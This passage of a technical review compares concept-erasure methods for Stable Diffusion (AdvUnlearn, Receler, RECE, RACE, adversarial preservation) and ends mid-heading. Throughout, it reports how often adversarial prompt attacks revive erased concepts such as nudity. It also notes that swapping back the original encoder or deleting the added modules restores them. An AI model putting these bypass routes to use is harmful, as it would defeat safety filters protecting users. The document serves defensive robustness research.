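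That evidence comes from causal tracing. Researchers corrupt the model's representation of a prompt, restore one layer's normal activity, and check whether the correct image returns. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) found that restoring the text encoder's first self-attention layer brought back images faithful to the caption in most cases, while restoring the fourth or fifth did not. In the UNet, the knowledge was spread over many layers.

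If the first layer held everything that matters, training it alone should be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this for nudity by training only the first $N$ of the encoder's 12 layers:

| Layers trained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 72.54% | 58.45% | 40.14% | 40.85% | 33.8% | 23.94% | 21.13% |
| CLIP score | 0.306 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.290 | 0.290 |

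With only the first layer trained, the attack succeeded on 103 of the 142 prompts, one fewer than against ESD on the UNet. Causal tracing therefore does not explain why the text encoder works so well for nudity. For styles and objects, Zhang and colleagues report that training the first layer alone gave satisfactory robustness, which fits the tracing results much better. Every version in the ablation starts from the first layer, so a larger $N$ adds both deeper layers and more trainable weights, and either could account for the improvement.

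Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found problems with editing only the first layer, even without an attack. They tested Diff-QuickFix, a method from the causal-tracing study that edits a single matrix in the encoder's first block. On 931 I2P prompts, it reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.310 to 0.273. They suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object, and that early layers supply cues such as posture and exposed skin, which later layers combine.

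Lee and colleagues therefore train the first block but compute the loss on the last block's output. Computing the loss downstream cannot be enough by itself, since AdvUnlearn computes its loss even further downstream, on the UNet's noise prediction, and its one-layer version still failed. The comparison is loose, though, because the two methods train the encoder towards different goals.

The storage explanation may also apply to only one generation of models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing finds no such concentrated location in the newer SD-XL and DeepFloyd. The argument from the order of operations does not depend on where knowledge is stored. Farashah and colleagues report good results from encoder training on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also uses a different kind of text encoder, T5.

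### Moving the encoder to other models

An encoder is a separate component, so a developer can train it once and install it in other models built for the same encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used it without further training in v1.5 and two customised versions of Stable Diffusion, DreamShaper and Protogen.

| Model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
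|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 | 19.34 |
| SD v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |

The encoder works as well in v1.5 as in v1.4, but this is an easy test because the two models are closely related. In DreamShaper, the attack still succeeds on 87 of 142 prompts. FID also rises by 4.4 there and by 3.8 in Protogen, compared with 2.6 in v1.4. Zhang and colleagues count these as successful transfers, and the ASR drops substantially. But if the erasure depended on the encoder alone, it should have worked equally well in these models. A differently trained UNet may produce different images from the same embeddings, and it may need less prompting to generate nudity.

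AdvUnlearn never changes the UNet, so the UNet keeps any ability it had to draw the target. *EraseFlow* (2025) describes pairing AdvUnlearn's encoder with a UNet from which another method had already erased the target. The combination removed the concept effectively, but the images matched their prompts slightly less well. To correct this, the encoder was trained further on AdvUnlearn's loss, with equal weights on erasure and retention.

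### Balancing erasure and retention

For nudity, with the whole text encoder trained, Zhang and colleagues report these results for different values of $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 13.18% | 18.31% | 21.13% | 27.46% | 27.46% | 35.21% | 36.63% |
| CLIP score | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.290 | 0.294 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.300 |

They chose 0.3 as a compromise. Since they made the choice from results like these, the headline ASR of 21.13% may be slightly flattering.

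At the other end of the range, $\gamma = 0.7$, AdvUnlearn has a CLIP score of 0.300, almost the same as the 0.302 of ESD on the UNet, but its ASR is 36.63%, compared with 73.24% for ESD. Its gain in robustness over ESD therefore doesn't come only from lower image quality.

At the default setting, removing nudity with AdvUnlearn noticeably weakens prompt matching. The CLIP score falls by 0.021, from 0.311 to 0.290, compared with a fall of 0.009 for ESD. Most of this difference is not visible in FID, which is 19.34 for AdvUnlearn and 18.18 for ESD. An altered encoder may encode harmless prompts incorrectly as well as harmful ones, and the UNet can then produce a high-quality image that doesn't match the prompt.

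The choice of retain set matters about as much as its weight. Zhang and colleagues compared four sets of equal size:

| Source of object classes | Screened by language model | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | yes | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| COCO | no | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| COCO | yes | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

With retain prompts built from ImageNet classes, the model does about as well on FID as with prompts built from COCO classes, and better on CLIP score. The results therefore show no sign that COCO prompts give the model an unfair advantage, even though both scores are computed from COCO captions.

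The ASR and the CLIP score both fall down this table, so a lower ASR might only reflect weaker protection. We can check this with the $\gamma$ results by comparing settings with similar CLIP scores. The unscreened COCO set has an ASR of 38.03% at a CLIP score of 0.293, while the screened set with $\gamma = 0.5$ has an ASR of 27.46% at 0.292. Screening therefore seems to improve the trade-off between ASR and CLIP score. The same check favours COCO over ImageNet, though the reason is unclear. With screening, ImageNet has an ASR of 45.07% at a CLIP score of 0.299, while COCO would have roughly 36% at the same score.

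Other design choices look less important by this standard. Training only five layers gives an ASR of 33.8% at a CLIP score of 0.298, close to the 35.21% that $\gamma = 0.6$ gives at the same score. So training fewer layers has mostly the same effect as increasing $\gamma$.

The same applies to part of the evidence for prefixes. Zhang and colleagues tried two alternatives in the inner search, replacing the target's prompt with the optimised embedding and adding the embedding to it. Replacement had an ASR of 36.63% and addition had 45.07%, against 21.13% for the prefix. But replacement had a CLIP score of 0.298, which again puts it near $\gamma = 0.6$. Addition was worse than replacement, since its ASR was about 8 points higher and its CLIP score, at 0.299, was only 0.001 higher. These comparisons rest on small differences in the CLIP score, and a rate near 21% on 142 prompts has a standard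 error of about 3.4 points, so only the larger gaps deserve much weight.

### Styles and objects

AdvUnlearn removes concepts more easily when they are usually tied to a name. The next table compares it with ESD on the UNet under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack. The original model has an FID of 16.70 and a CLIP score of 0.311.

| Target concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, AdvUnlearn | FID, ESD | FID, AdvUnlearn | CLIP, ESD | CLIP, AdvUnlearn |
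|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% | 2% | 18.71 | 16.96 | 0.304 | 0.308 |
| Church | 60% | 6% | 20.95 | 18.06 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| Parachute | 58% | 14% | 21.4 | 17.78 | 0.299 | 0.306 |
| Tench | 48% | 4% | 18.12 | 17.26 | 0.301 | 0.307 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 8% | 24.81 | 17.92 | 0.290 | 0.305 |

AdvUnlearn beats ESD on all three measures for every target, and the drop in CLIP score is between 0.003 and 0.006, smaller than the drop for nudity. The sample images also suggest that the model still follows the rest of a prompt. When prompted for a garbage truck in a parking lot, a model that had unlearned garbage trucks generated a picture of the parking lot.

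AdvUnlearn's 2% for Van Gogh may miss paintings that still look somewhat like his. It probably uses the same strict criterion as the earlier first-guess test, since ESD's 36% here is close to its 32% there. Each object test also has only 50 prompts, and results can vary between experiments. For tench, the same attack on ESD gave 36% in the earlier test and 48% in this one.

ESD is also a weak baseline for retention. AdvUnlearn's advantage over other methods depends on the target. For churches, SalUn and EraseDiff preserve other images slightly better than AdvUnlearn, with FIDs of 17.38 and 17.46, but the attack succeeds against them 62% and 52% of the time. ScissorHands matches AdvUnlearn's attack success rate (ASR) of 6%, but its FID is 68.02. For tench, the results are much closer. EraseDiff has an ASR of 16%, with a slightly better FID and CLIP score than AdvUnlearn, and SalUn has an ASR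 of 14%. Neither method uses adversarial search in training.

All these rates come from attacks on the text. An attack that learns a new embedding from pictures of the target still recovered Van Gogh's style in 28% of attempts and churches in 36%.

### What the search costs in time

On a single RTX A6000 graphics card, one iteration of AdvUnlearn takes 78.57 seconds, so 1,000 iterations take almost 22 hours. Most of that time goes into the inner search. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a variant that replaces the 30 steps with one, borrowing the fast gradient sign method from adversarial training of image classifiers:

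$$\delta = \delta_0 - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c_e + \delta_0)\big)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the random starting prefix, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $c_e + \delta_0$ is the prompt with the prefix attached. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every coordinate of the prefix moves by the same amount, $\alpha$.

With one inner step instead of 30, an iteration takes 12.13 seconds, and the full run takes about 3.4 hours. The timings for the two settings imply that each inner step takes about 2.3 seconds and the rest of the iteration about 10. The ASR for nudity rises from 21.13% to 28.87%, or 11 more successful prompts, and FID rises from 19.34 to 19.92. Much of the method's robustness evidently does not require a thorough search for the worst prompt. With samples this small, the difference between 30 steps and one could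 partly be chance.

Later papers differ on how long AdvUnlearn takes. *AEGIS* (2026) gives 31.23 hours for AdvUnlearn, 5.43 for its one-step variant and 1.01 for ESD, all on the same type of card and for the same number of iterations. *UnHype* (2026) gives 146.62 minutes for AdvUnlearn and 41.27 for ESD, citing figures from the paper on STEREO, another adversarial defence. AdvUnlearn therefore takes about 31 times as long as ESD in *AEGIS*, but less than four times as long in *UnHype*. Faster hardware cannot explain such a large change in the ratio. The lower figure may refer to the one-step variant, which takes about five times as long as ESD in *AEGIS*.

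## How does RACE make erasure cover nearby embeddings?

AdvUnlearn searches for a prefix that can lie anywhere in embedding space. RACE (Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure) searches close to the target concept's embedding and runs each search at a single timestep. Receler and RECE, two methods from the same period, also alternate between searching for inputs that revive the erased concept and repairing the model, but they change different parts of it.

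### Receler: erasure in added modules

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves all the original weights unchanged. It inserts a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer of the UNet and adds the eraser's output to that layer's output. Together, the erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the UNet.

Training alternates between the erasers and a soft prompt, a set of freely adjustable embedding vectors attached to the target's embedding. While the erasers are fixed, gradient descent adjusts the soft prompt to reduce the attack loss that AdvUnlearn later used. It then updates the erasers to reduce the ESD loss, holding the soft prompt fixed.

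A further loss limits where the erasers may act. Cross-attention maps show how strongly each part of the image attends to the target's words. Huang and colleagues average these maps and apply a threshold, which gives a mask $M$ equal to 1 where the target appears and 0 elsewhere. The loss penalises anything the erasers add outside it:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|o^l \odot (1-M)\|^2$$

Here $o^l$ is the eraser's output in layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. When the target is a car, any change to the street behind it adds to the loss, but changes within the car's area do not.

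To see what each component contributes, Huang and colleagues erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. Their test prompts paraphrased the class, for example by describing a stealth bomber instead of an airplane. They used an object detector to check whether the erased class appeared in the images, and whether the other nine classes appeared in images that should show them.

| Version | Erased class found | Other classes found |
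|---|---|---|
| Whole model trained on the ESD loss | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers and mask | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers and adversarial prompts | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Erasers, mask and adversarial prompts | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Adversarial prompts reduce detections of the erased class by 14 points but also lower those of the other classes by 1.2 points. Adding the mask more than recovers the loss on the other classes and improves erasure, whereas the retention penalty in AdvUnlearn's UNet version weakened erasure. The two results are hard to compare because paraphrases are much easier to resist than optimised prompts. However, Receler also did well under attack. P4D, which needs the model's weights, succeeded against it 31.2% of the time for nudity, compared with 54.3% for ESD.

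When the weights are public, a user can delete the erasers and get the target concept back, because the original UNet is still intact.

### RECE: solving for the worst embedding

RECE edits the model's own weights but needs no gradient descent. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from UCE, a closed-form method that changes only the matrices producing the keys and values in cross-attention. For an original matrix $W_0$, a target embedding $c_e$ and a replacement embedding $c_r$ (for nudity, the empty prompt), UCE solves

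$$\min_W \|Wc_e - W_0c_r\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\!\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_{\text{retain}}}\!\|Wc - W_0c\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\|W-W_0\|_F^2 .$$

Every term is quadratic in $W$, so the minimum has an exact formula:

$$W = W_0\Big(c_rc_e^\top + \lambda_1\sum_c cc^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)\Big(c_ec_e^\top + \lambda_1\sum_c cc^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1}$$

The search for an adversarial embedding $c'$ is just as direct. It looks for the embedding whose keys and values in the edited model come closest to those of the target in the original model. With $i$ running over the edited matrices,

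$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \|W_ic' - W_{0,i}c_e\|_2^2 + \lambda\|c'\|_2^2, \qquad c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^\top W_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^\top W_{0,i}\Big)c_e .$$

RECE then erases $c'$ with UCE's formula and repeats the process. The $\lambda$ term keeps $c'$ small because erasing a large embedding visibly damaged unrelated images, while erasing a zero embedding would change nothing.

To see the compromise in one dimension, suppose the original weight is 1, the target embedding is 1, and UCE has reduced the weight to 0.2. Without the penalty, the search returns $c' = 5$, which restores the original output of 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Gong and colleagues use for nudity, it returns about 1.43, and the output is only 0.29. The smaller embedding is safer to erase but represents less of the target. In their experiments, the penalised embedding still made the UCE-edited model produce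 nudity.

The procedure takes 3.4 seconds on an RTX 3090 card, compared with 3,720 for ESD, and changes 2.23% of the UNet's parameters. In images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts, a detector found 66 exposed body parts, down from 646 with the original model. UCE alone left 186 and ESD left 121. Ring-A-Bell, an attack that needs no access to the model, succeeded 13.38% of the time, compared with 69.72% for ESD. But UnlearnDiffAtk, which needs the model's weights, succeeded 65.49% of the time, barely below the 66.20% for ESD.

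Gong and colleagues stopped RECE after three rounds because the embeddings from later rounds no longer produced nudity, and erasing them only damaged other images. An attacker with the weights still succeeded on about two prompts in three. RECE's closed form exactly solves the narrow problem of reproducing the keys and values of one word, but an attacker can use any embedding that leads to the same kind of picture.

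### The box around the target

RACE sends its candidate embeddings through the UNet instead. Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, begin with a model that ESD has already edited. In each iteration they draw noise $\epsilon$ and a random timestep $t$, then denoise down to $t$ with the target concept as the prompt, which gives the latent $z_t$. They then look for a small change $\delta$ to the target's embedding:

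$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1} \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e+\delta, t)\|_2^2$$

The constraint allows each coordinate to move by at most 0.1, so the candidates fill a box centred on $c_e$. The search is projected gradient descent, the standard attack in adversarial training of image classifiers. It starts at a random point in the box and takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-0.1,\,0.1]}\Big(\delta - 0.025\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e+\delta,t)\|_2^2\big)\Big).$$

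Each step moves every coordinate by 0.025, and clipping returns any coordinate that leaves the box to its edge. Ten steps can move a coordinate by 0.25, and the box is 0.2 wide, so they can reach any corner from any starting point. The 0.1 bound applies to each coordinate separately. Stable Diffusion v1.4's text encoder gives each token 768 coordinates, so moving them all by 0.1 shifts the token's vector by about 2.8.

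One weight update follows, using the ESD loss at the altered embedding:

$$\ell_{\text{RACE}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e+\delta,t) - \epsilon_{\text{goal}}\|_2^2$$

Kim and colleagues repeat this 3,000 times for styles and explicit content and 2,000 times for objects. A full run therefore takes up to 30,000 steps on $\delta$, as many as AdvUnlearn takes on its prefixes. RACE also takes up to three times as many steps on the weights as AdvUnlearn does.

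### Why one timestep can be enough

Earlier attacks optimised a prompt over many timesteps, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times during training. Kim and colleagues took their shortcut from research on classification. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, add noise to a photograph, have Stable Diffusion predict the noise under each candidate caption, and choose the caption with the smallest error. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives approximately

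$$p_\theta(c_i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E_i)}{\sum_j \exp(-E_j)}, \qquad E_i = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i,t)\|_2^2 .$$

RACE minimises the same error, but searches over all the embeddings in the box instead of a list of captions. If $z_t$ comes from an image of the target, the search finds the embedding that fits that image best according to the edited model.

$E_i$ is an average over all timesteps, but one timestep can carry much of the information. When Li and colleagues classified photographs of pets from a single timestep, accuracy was highest near the middle, at $t = 500$. They also found that the error for one caption varied widely between noise samples, while the difference in error between two captions on the same sample was much steadier. RACE also compares embeddings on the same sample, because it keeps the noise and the latent fixed through all ten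 steps.

Li and colleagues found that reusing the same few timesteps worked less well than spreading them evenly, probably because reuse biases the estimate. RACE draws a new timestep in every iteration, so its 3,000 searches cover the whole range even though each uses a single timestep.

Kim and colleagues tested the search on a nudity-erased ESD model with 142 I2P prompts, at timesteps 100 apart. The search revived nudity from a single timestep, with increasing success above $t = 500$, whereas the classifier's accuracy falls on both sides of 500. In the test, the model denoised with the plain embedding down to $t$ and with the altered one from there on, so a larger $t$ meant more steps with the altered embedding. This may explain why the search's results differ from the classifier's.

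The argument from classification also has a gap. Kim and colleagues' derivation takes $z_t$ from an image that shows the target concept, but their training algorithm makes $z_t$ by partial denoising with a model that may no longer draw the target. The embedding that best fits such a latent may not revive the concept. The experiment therefore supports using a single timestep more strongly than the theory does.

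### One goal for every embedding in the box

In the RACE loss, $\delta$ appears only in the prediction of the model under training, while the goal still uses the frozen model's prediction for the unperturbed target $c_e$, with $\eta = 1$. Kim and colleagues compared this with direct substitution, which puts $c_e+\delta$ in both places. For nudity, direct substitution gave a worse FID (33.12 against 25.16) and a lower CLIP score (0.726 against 0.745), and it left nudity in more of the images from unattacked I2P prompts (8% against 5%).

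The two-dimensional example from earlier sections suggests why. The original model predicts $(1, 0.5)$ for the target. Suppose it predicts $(1.3, 0.2)$ for one altered embedding and $(0.6, 1.1)$ for another. Direct substitution sets the goals $(-1.3, -0.2)$ and $(-0.6, -1.1)$, while RACE sets $(-1, -0.5)$ for both. The search picks $\delta$ for its effect on the edited model, so the same $\delta$ may add features unrelated to nudity in the original model. Direct substitution trains the edited model to reverse those features as well.

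AdvUnlearn's formula, taken literally, is the substituted form. But its prefix changes the prompt differently, so the size of this effect may not be the same for AdvUnlearn.

### Results by concept

The table shows ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk, and FID on 5,000 images from COCO captions.

| Target concept | ASR, ESD | ASR, RACE | FID, ESD | FID, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% | 4% | 19.16 | 20.65 |
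| Nudity | 80% | 47% | 18.88 | 25.16 |
| Violence | 79% | 68% | 21.55 | 28.71 |
| Illegal acts | 85% | 80% | 21.50 | 24.87 |
| Church | 68% | 38% | 19.68 | 23.92 |
| Golf ball | 16% | 6% | 20.64 | 25.38 |
| Parachute | 60% | 38% | 19.72 | 26.42 |

RACE clearly works best for Van Gogh, where the attack almost stops working, FID rises by only 1.5, and the CLIP score improves slightly. For nudity and churches, the ASR falls by 30 points or more but remains high, and image quality drops considerably. P4D's success rate also falls, from 75% to 49% for nudity and from 58% to 26% for churches.

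RACE does little against illegal acts. A drop from 85% to 80% on 98 prompts is about the size of the sampling error, and FID still rises by 3.4. Even without an attack, 20% of the prompts produce an image that the classifier flags. Kim and colleagues blame the choice of keyword. They used CLIP to measure how well each keyword matched the explicit images the unedited model produced from the test prompts. "Nudity" scored 0.658, "violence" 0.533 and "illegal act" 0.526, and the improvements follow the same order.

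Three concepts are few for a correlation, and the last two scores are almost equal, but the explanation is plausible because the box can only cover variations on the embedding at its centre. RECE has a similar problem. When Gong and colleagues prompted the original model with "nudity", a detector found 89 exposed female body parts and only one male part. After erasure, female detections on I2P fell from 204 to 8, while male detections fell only from 56 to 10.

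Kim and colleagues tested RACE only against attacks that build prompts from existing tokens. RACE fares worse against an attack that learns a new embedding from pictures of the target. In one example from *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025), such an attack makes the model generate a garbage truck again after RACE has erased the concept.

One of their experiments may explain this failure. For each of five concepts, they learned a family of embeddings that all produced it, then erased one of them with Kumari's method. The others stopped working too, even those with a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to the erased one. The embeddings that revived the concept afterwards had a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the original family. Ordinary erasure therefore already covered nearby embeddings, and those that could still produce the concept were much farther away. Nguyen and colleagues measured tokens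 before they enter the text encoder, while RACE's box applies to the encoder's output, so these similarities can't be compared exactly with a bound of 0.1. But they suggest that a search confined to embeddings near the target will miss some of the ones that matter.

### Damage to other concepts

Kim and colleagues tested the effect on harmless objects by generating pictures of ImageNet classes and having a classifier label them. The figures below give the classifier's accuracy on the erased class and on the other classes.

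| Erased class | Erased, ESD | Erased, RACE | Others, ESD | Others, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 16% | 2% | 57% | 53% |
| Golf ball | 4% | 0% | 45% | 35% |
| Parachute | 6% | 2% | 57% | 41% |

The RACE paper calls the decrease on other classes slight. That is fair for churches, but when RACE erases parachutes, the other classes drop 16 points, in addition to any drop ESD had already caused.

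The RACE paper tests two changes to the method, both on nudity. The first adds an L1 penalty, $0.1\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_1$, on the distance from the original weights. This improves FID only from 25.16 to 24.42, but raises the ASR from 47% to 62%. The penalty reverses almost half of RACE's robustness gain over ESD, but only about an eighth of its increase in FID. Linear interpolation between the ESD and RACE results gives an FID of about 22.3 at an ASR of 62%, which is better than the penalised model's 24.42.

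The second change also erases the three terms closest to "nudity" in CLIP's embedding space: "nude", "nsfw" and "bare". The ASR barely changes, from 47% to 46%, while P4D's success rate falls from 49% to 42%. The share of unattacked I2P prompts that produce nudity falls from 5% to 2%, so erasing synonyms helps most with prompts that aren't adversarial. Image quality gets much worse, with FID rising to 30.97.

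Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the trade-off between robustness and quality, one of which is the choice of layers to train. Following ESD, they train the cross-attention layers for styles and the rest of the UNet for everything else, and Van Gogh is the only target in the main table whose erasure did not seriously damage image quality. But Van Gogh is also the only style in the table, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the layers from that of the concept type. AdvUnlearn trains the same text encoder with the same retention weight for styles and objects, and erasing Van Gogh still raised FID the least, by 0.3 compared with 0.6 to 1.4 for the four objects. Erasing styles thus seems to harm image quality less, whichever layers are trained.

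Their other explanation is that related concepts overlap in the model's latent space, so erasing a region around the target also affects nearby concepts. This may well happen, but it would mainly damage similar concepts. FID also rises on everyday photographs that mostly have little to do with parachutes or golf balls, so the measured damage is broader than this explanation accounts for.

Longer training is a simpler possible explanation for the damage. RACE adds 2,000 or 3,000 updates to a model that ESD has already edited with 1,000. Training ESD for equally long with $\delta = 0$ would show how much of the damage comes from covering the box, but Kim and colleagues' comparisons do not include this control.

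### Training without a retain set

RACE also lacks AdvUnlearn's retain set, which makes it simpler to run. The only text it needs is the name of the target, so users don't have to write or screen a list of prompts. There is no retention weight to tune, and each update skips the extra passes through the edited and original models that a retention penalty requires.

A comparison with the UNet results of Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of what this choice does to erasure and image quality:

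| Nudity removal, UNet trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 47% | 25.16 |
| AdvUnlearn without retain set | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn with retain set | 64.79% | 19.88 |

The FIDs come from different numbers of images, but ESD's starting FID is similar in both papers (18.88 and 18.18). RACE searches a small box and AdvUnlearn searches an unbounded prefix, yet their results are almost the same when neither uses a retain set. On the UNet, the shape of the search therefore appears to matter less than protecting other concepts. The missing retain set probably explains most of RACE's lower ASR and worse FID compared with the full AdvUnlearn objective.

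## How do adversarial preservation and AGE choose what to protect?

Adversarial preservation and AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure) choose what to protect during training, whereas AdvUnlearn protects a fixed list of 243 prompts and RACE has no retention term. Their inner search is for the concept that the erasure changes most, rather than for a prompt that brings back the erased concept. The next weight update is meant to undo that change.

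### Which concepts an erasure damages

A common way to limit damage to other concepts is to protect a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion v1.4, generated 200 images for each of several other concepts with the original and edited models, and measured how far the CLIP score fell. Erasing "nudity" lowered the scores for "men", "women" and "person" but hardly affected "bamboo". Erasing "garbage truck" lowered them for "boat", "car" and "bus". The scores for neutral prompts barely changed in either case, so penalizing changes to those prompts does little to limit the damage.

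They then erased "garbage truck" several times, protecting a different concept each time. In the slides for this work, *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Bui (2025) ranks "road" above "lexus" and "lexus" above the empty prompt for keeping other concepts intact, though a designer might have expected a make of car to protect vehicles better than a road. Finding the concept by search worked best. When they erased nudity, protecting "person" worked much better than protecting a neutral prompt.

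### The adversarial preservation loss

Leaving out the latent and timestep, which are the same throughout, Bui and colleagues solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c_a\in\mathcal{R}}\;\|\epsilon_\theta(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_n)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_a)\|_2^2 .$$

Here $c_n$ is a neutral prompt used as the replacement concept, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a vocabulary without the target. The protected concept $c_a$ appears only in the retention term, so the search looks for the concept on which the edited and original models differ most. Search and training share one loss, as in adversarial training for image classifiers. AdvUnlearn needed separate losses to avoid maximising an unbounded error, but that risk does not arise here because the outer problem only minimises squared distances.

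Bui and colleagues first tried the search with projected gradient descent, starting from the target's own embedding and changing it to increase the retention term. The embedding soon produced no recognisable object, only a background in the object's colours. They explain on their project page that words occupy isolated points in the embedding space, so a gradient step is unlikely to land on one. This is acceptable for AdvUnlearn and RACE, because an attacker with access to the model can supply an embedding that matches no word. But protecting an embedding that no ordinary prompt produces has little benefit.

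The final method therefore searches over weights on real words. Each word $i$ has an adjustable score $l_i$, and the Gumbel-Softmax function turns the scores into weights:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp((l_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp((l_j+g_j)/\tau)}$$

The $g_i$ are random noise, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the highest score dominates. Suppose three words have scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, with no noise. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 39%, 32% and 29%. At 0.1, they are 84%, 11% and 4%. The weighted average of the words' embeddings then replaces $c_a$. Gradient ascent can adjust the weights because they vary smoothly with the scores. A low temperature keeps the average close to a single word's embedding.

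Training updates the UNet 1,000 times, with two search steps before each update and $\lambda=1$. It takes less than an hour on an A100 for most concepts and less than six hours for nudity. Bui argues against editing the text encoder, which AdvUnlearn does, because anyone with the model can put the original encoder back.

### How well the search works

Searching a large vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so Bui and colleagues start with the 3,000 most common English words and keep those closest to the target in the text encoder's embedding space. They keep 50 for nudity and 100 for other concepts.

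The paper's appendix gives reasons to doubt this filter. Among the prompts compared, the empty prompt was the second closest to "nudity", after "naked", yet its CLIP score fell least. The published shortlist for "nudity" contains "naked", "sexual" and "breast", but not "men", "women" or "person", which were among the most damaged concepts in the first experiment. The shortlist for "Church" starts with "church", although the formula excludes the target. The search can therefore protect part of what should be erased and miss the concepts that most need protection.

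The words the search finds are also hard to interpret. While one model unlearned garbage trucks, the protected word changed from "truck" to "title", then to "morning" and finally to "great". Bui and colleagues note that the images produced by these words changed smoothly, and they consider it an advantage that the search follows images instead of keywords. Noise could also explain some of the changes, because it determines which word dominates while the scores are still nearly equal.

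In a test on Imagenette, a longer search made retention worse. A classifier's first guess was correct for 63.80% of images of the retained classes with two search steps per update, but only 54.12% with eight. Erasure hardly changed. If the search reliably found the concept most in need of protection, extra steps should help.

### NetFive and the locality of damage

Adversarial preservation still maps every target to the same neutral prompt. When Bui and colleagues erased five objects at once, images of different targets, such as garbage trucks and cassette players, collapsed into similar backgrounds. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) then studied how the replacement affects the damage in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They built NetFive, a test set of 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment.

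Each group has a main class and four related ones. The related classes are ones that often appeared in a ResNet-50 classifier's top ten predictions across 500 generated images of the main class. For the English springer, a breed of spaniel, the top ten included "Clumber spaniel" for 315 images and "Border collie" for 39.

They then erased one concept at a time and generated 500 images of each of the 25 classes. If $G_0(c)$ is the share of images in which the classifier finds class $c$ among its first five guesses, and $G_{c_e}(c)$ is the same share after erasing $c_e$, the damage is

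$$\Delta(c_e,c)=G_0(c)-G_{c_e}(c).$$

When the empty prompt was the replacement, erasing a concept mainly damaged closely related ones. Erasing the English springer considerably reduced detection of the other dogs but left most of the other classes almost unchanged. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also had little effect on most of the 25 classes.

The two exceptions were "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells) and "oboe", which got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model already drew them unreliably, with detection rates of about 60%. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the exceptions were "bell cote" and "projector".

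The damage was also asymmetric, so erasing class A could harm class B more than erasing B harmed A. This doesn't follow from the linear-layer argument for why damage spreads alone, because the overlap between two embeddings is the same in both directions. The asymmetry may come from the size of the update each target requires, or from how reliably the model draws each class. The two exceptions suggest that reliability matters.

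Only strong effects are local. Bui and colleagues found weaker damage to unrelated classes when they used stricter measures, such as the classifier's first guess. Other studies found a similar pattern with different tests. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much more damage to a target's neighbours than to random unrelated concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasure suppressed a target's close neighbours but had less effect on more distant variants, even those that should have disappeared with the target.

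### Replacing the English springer

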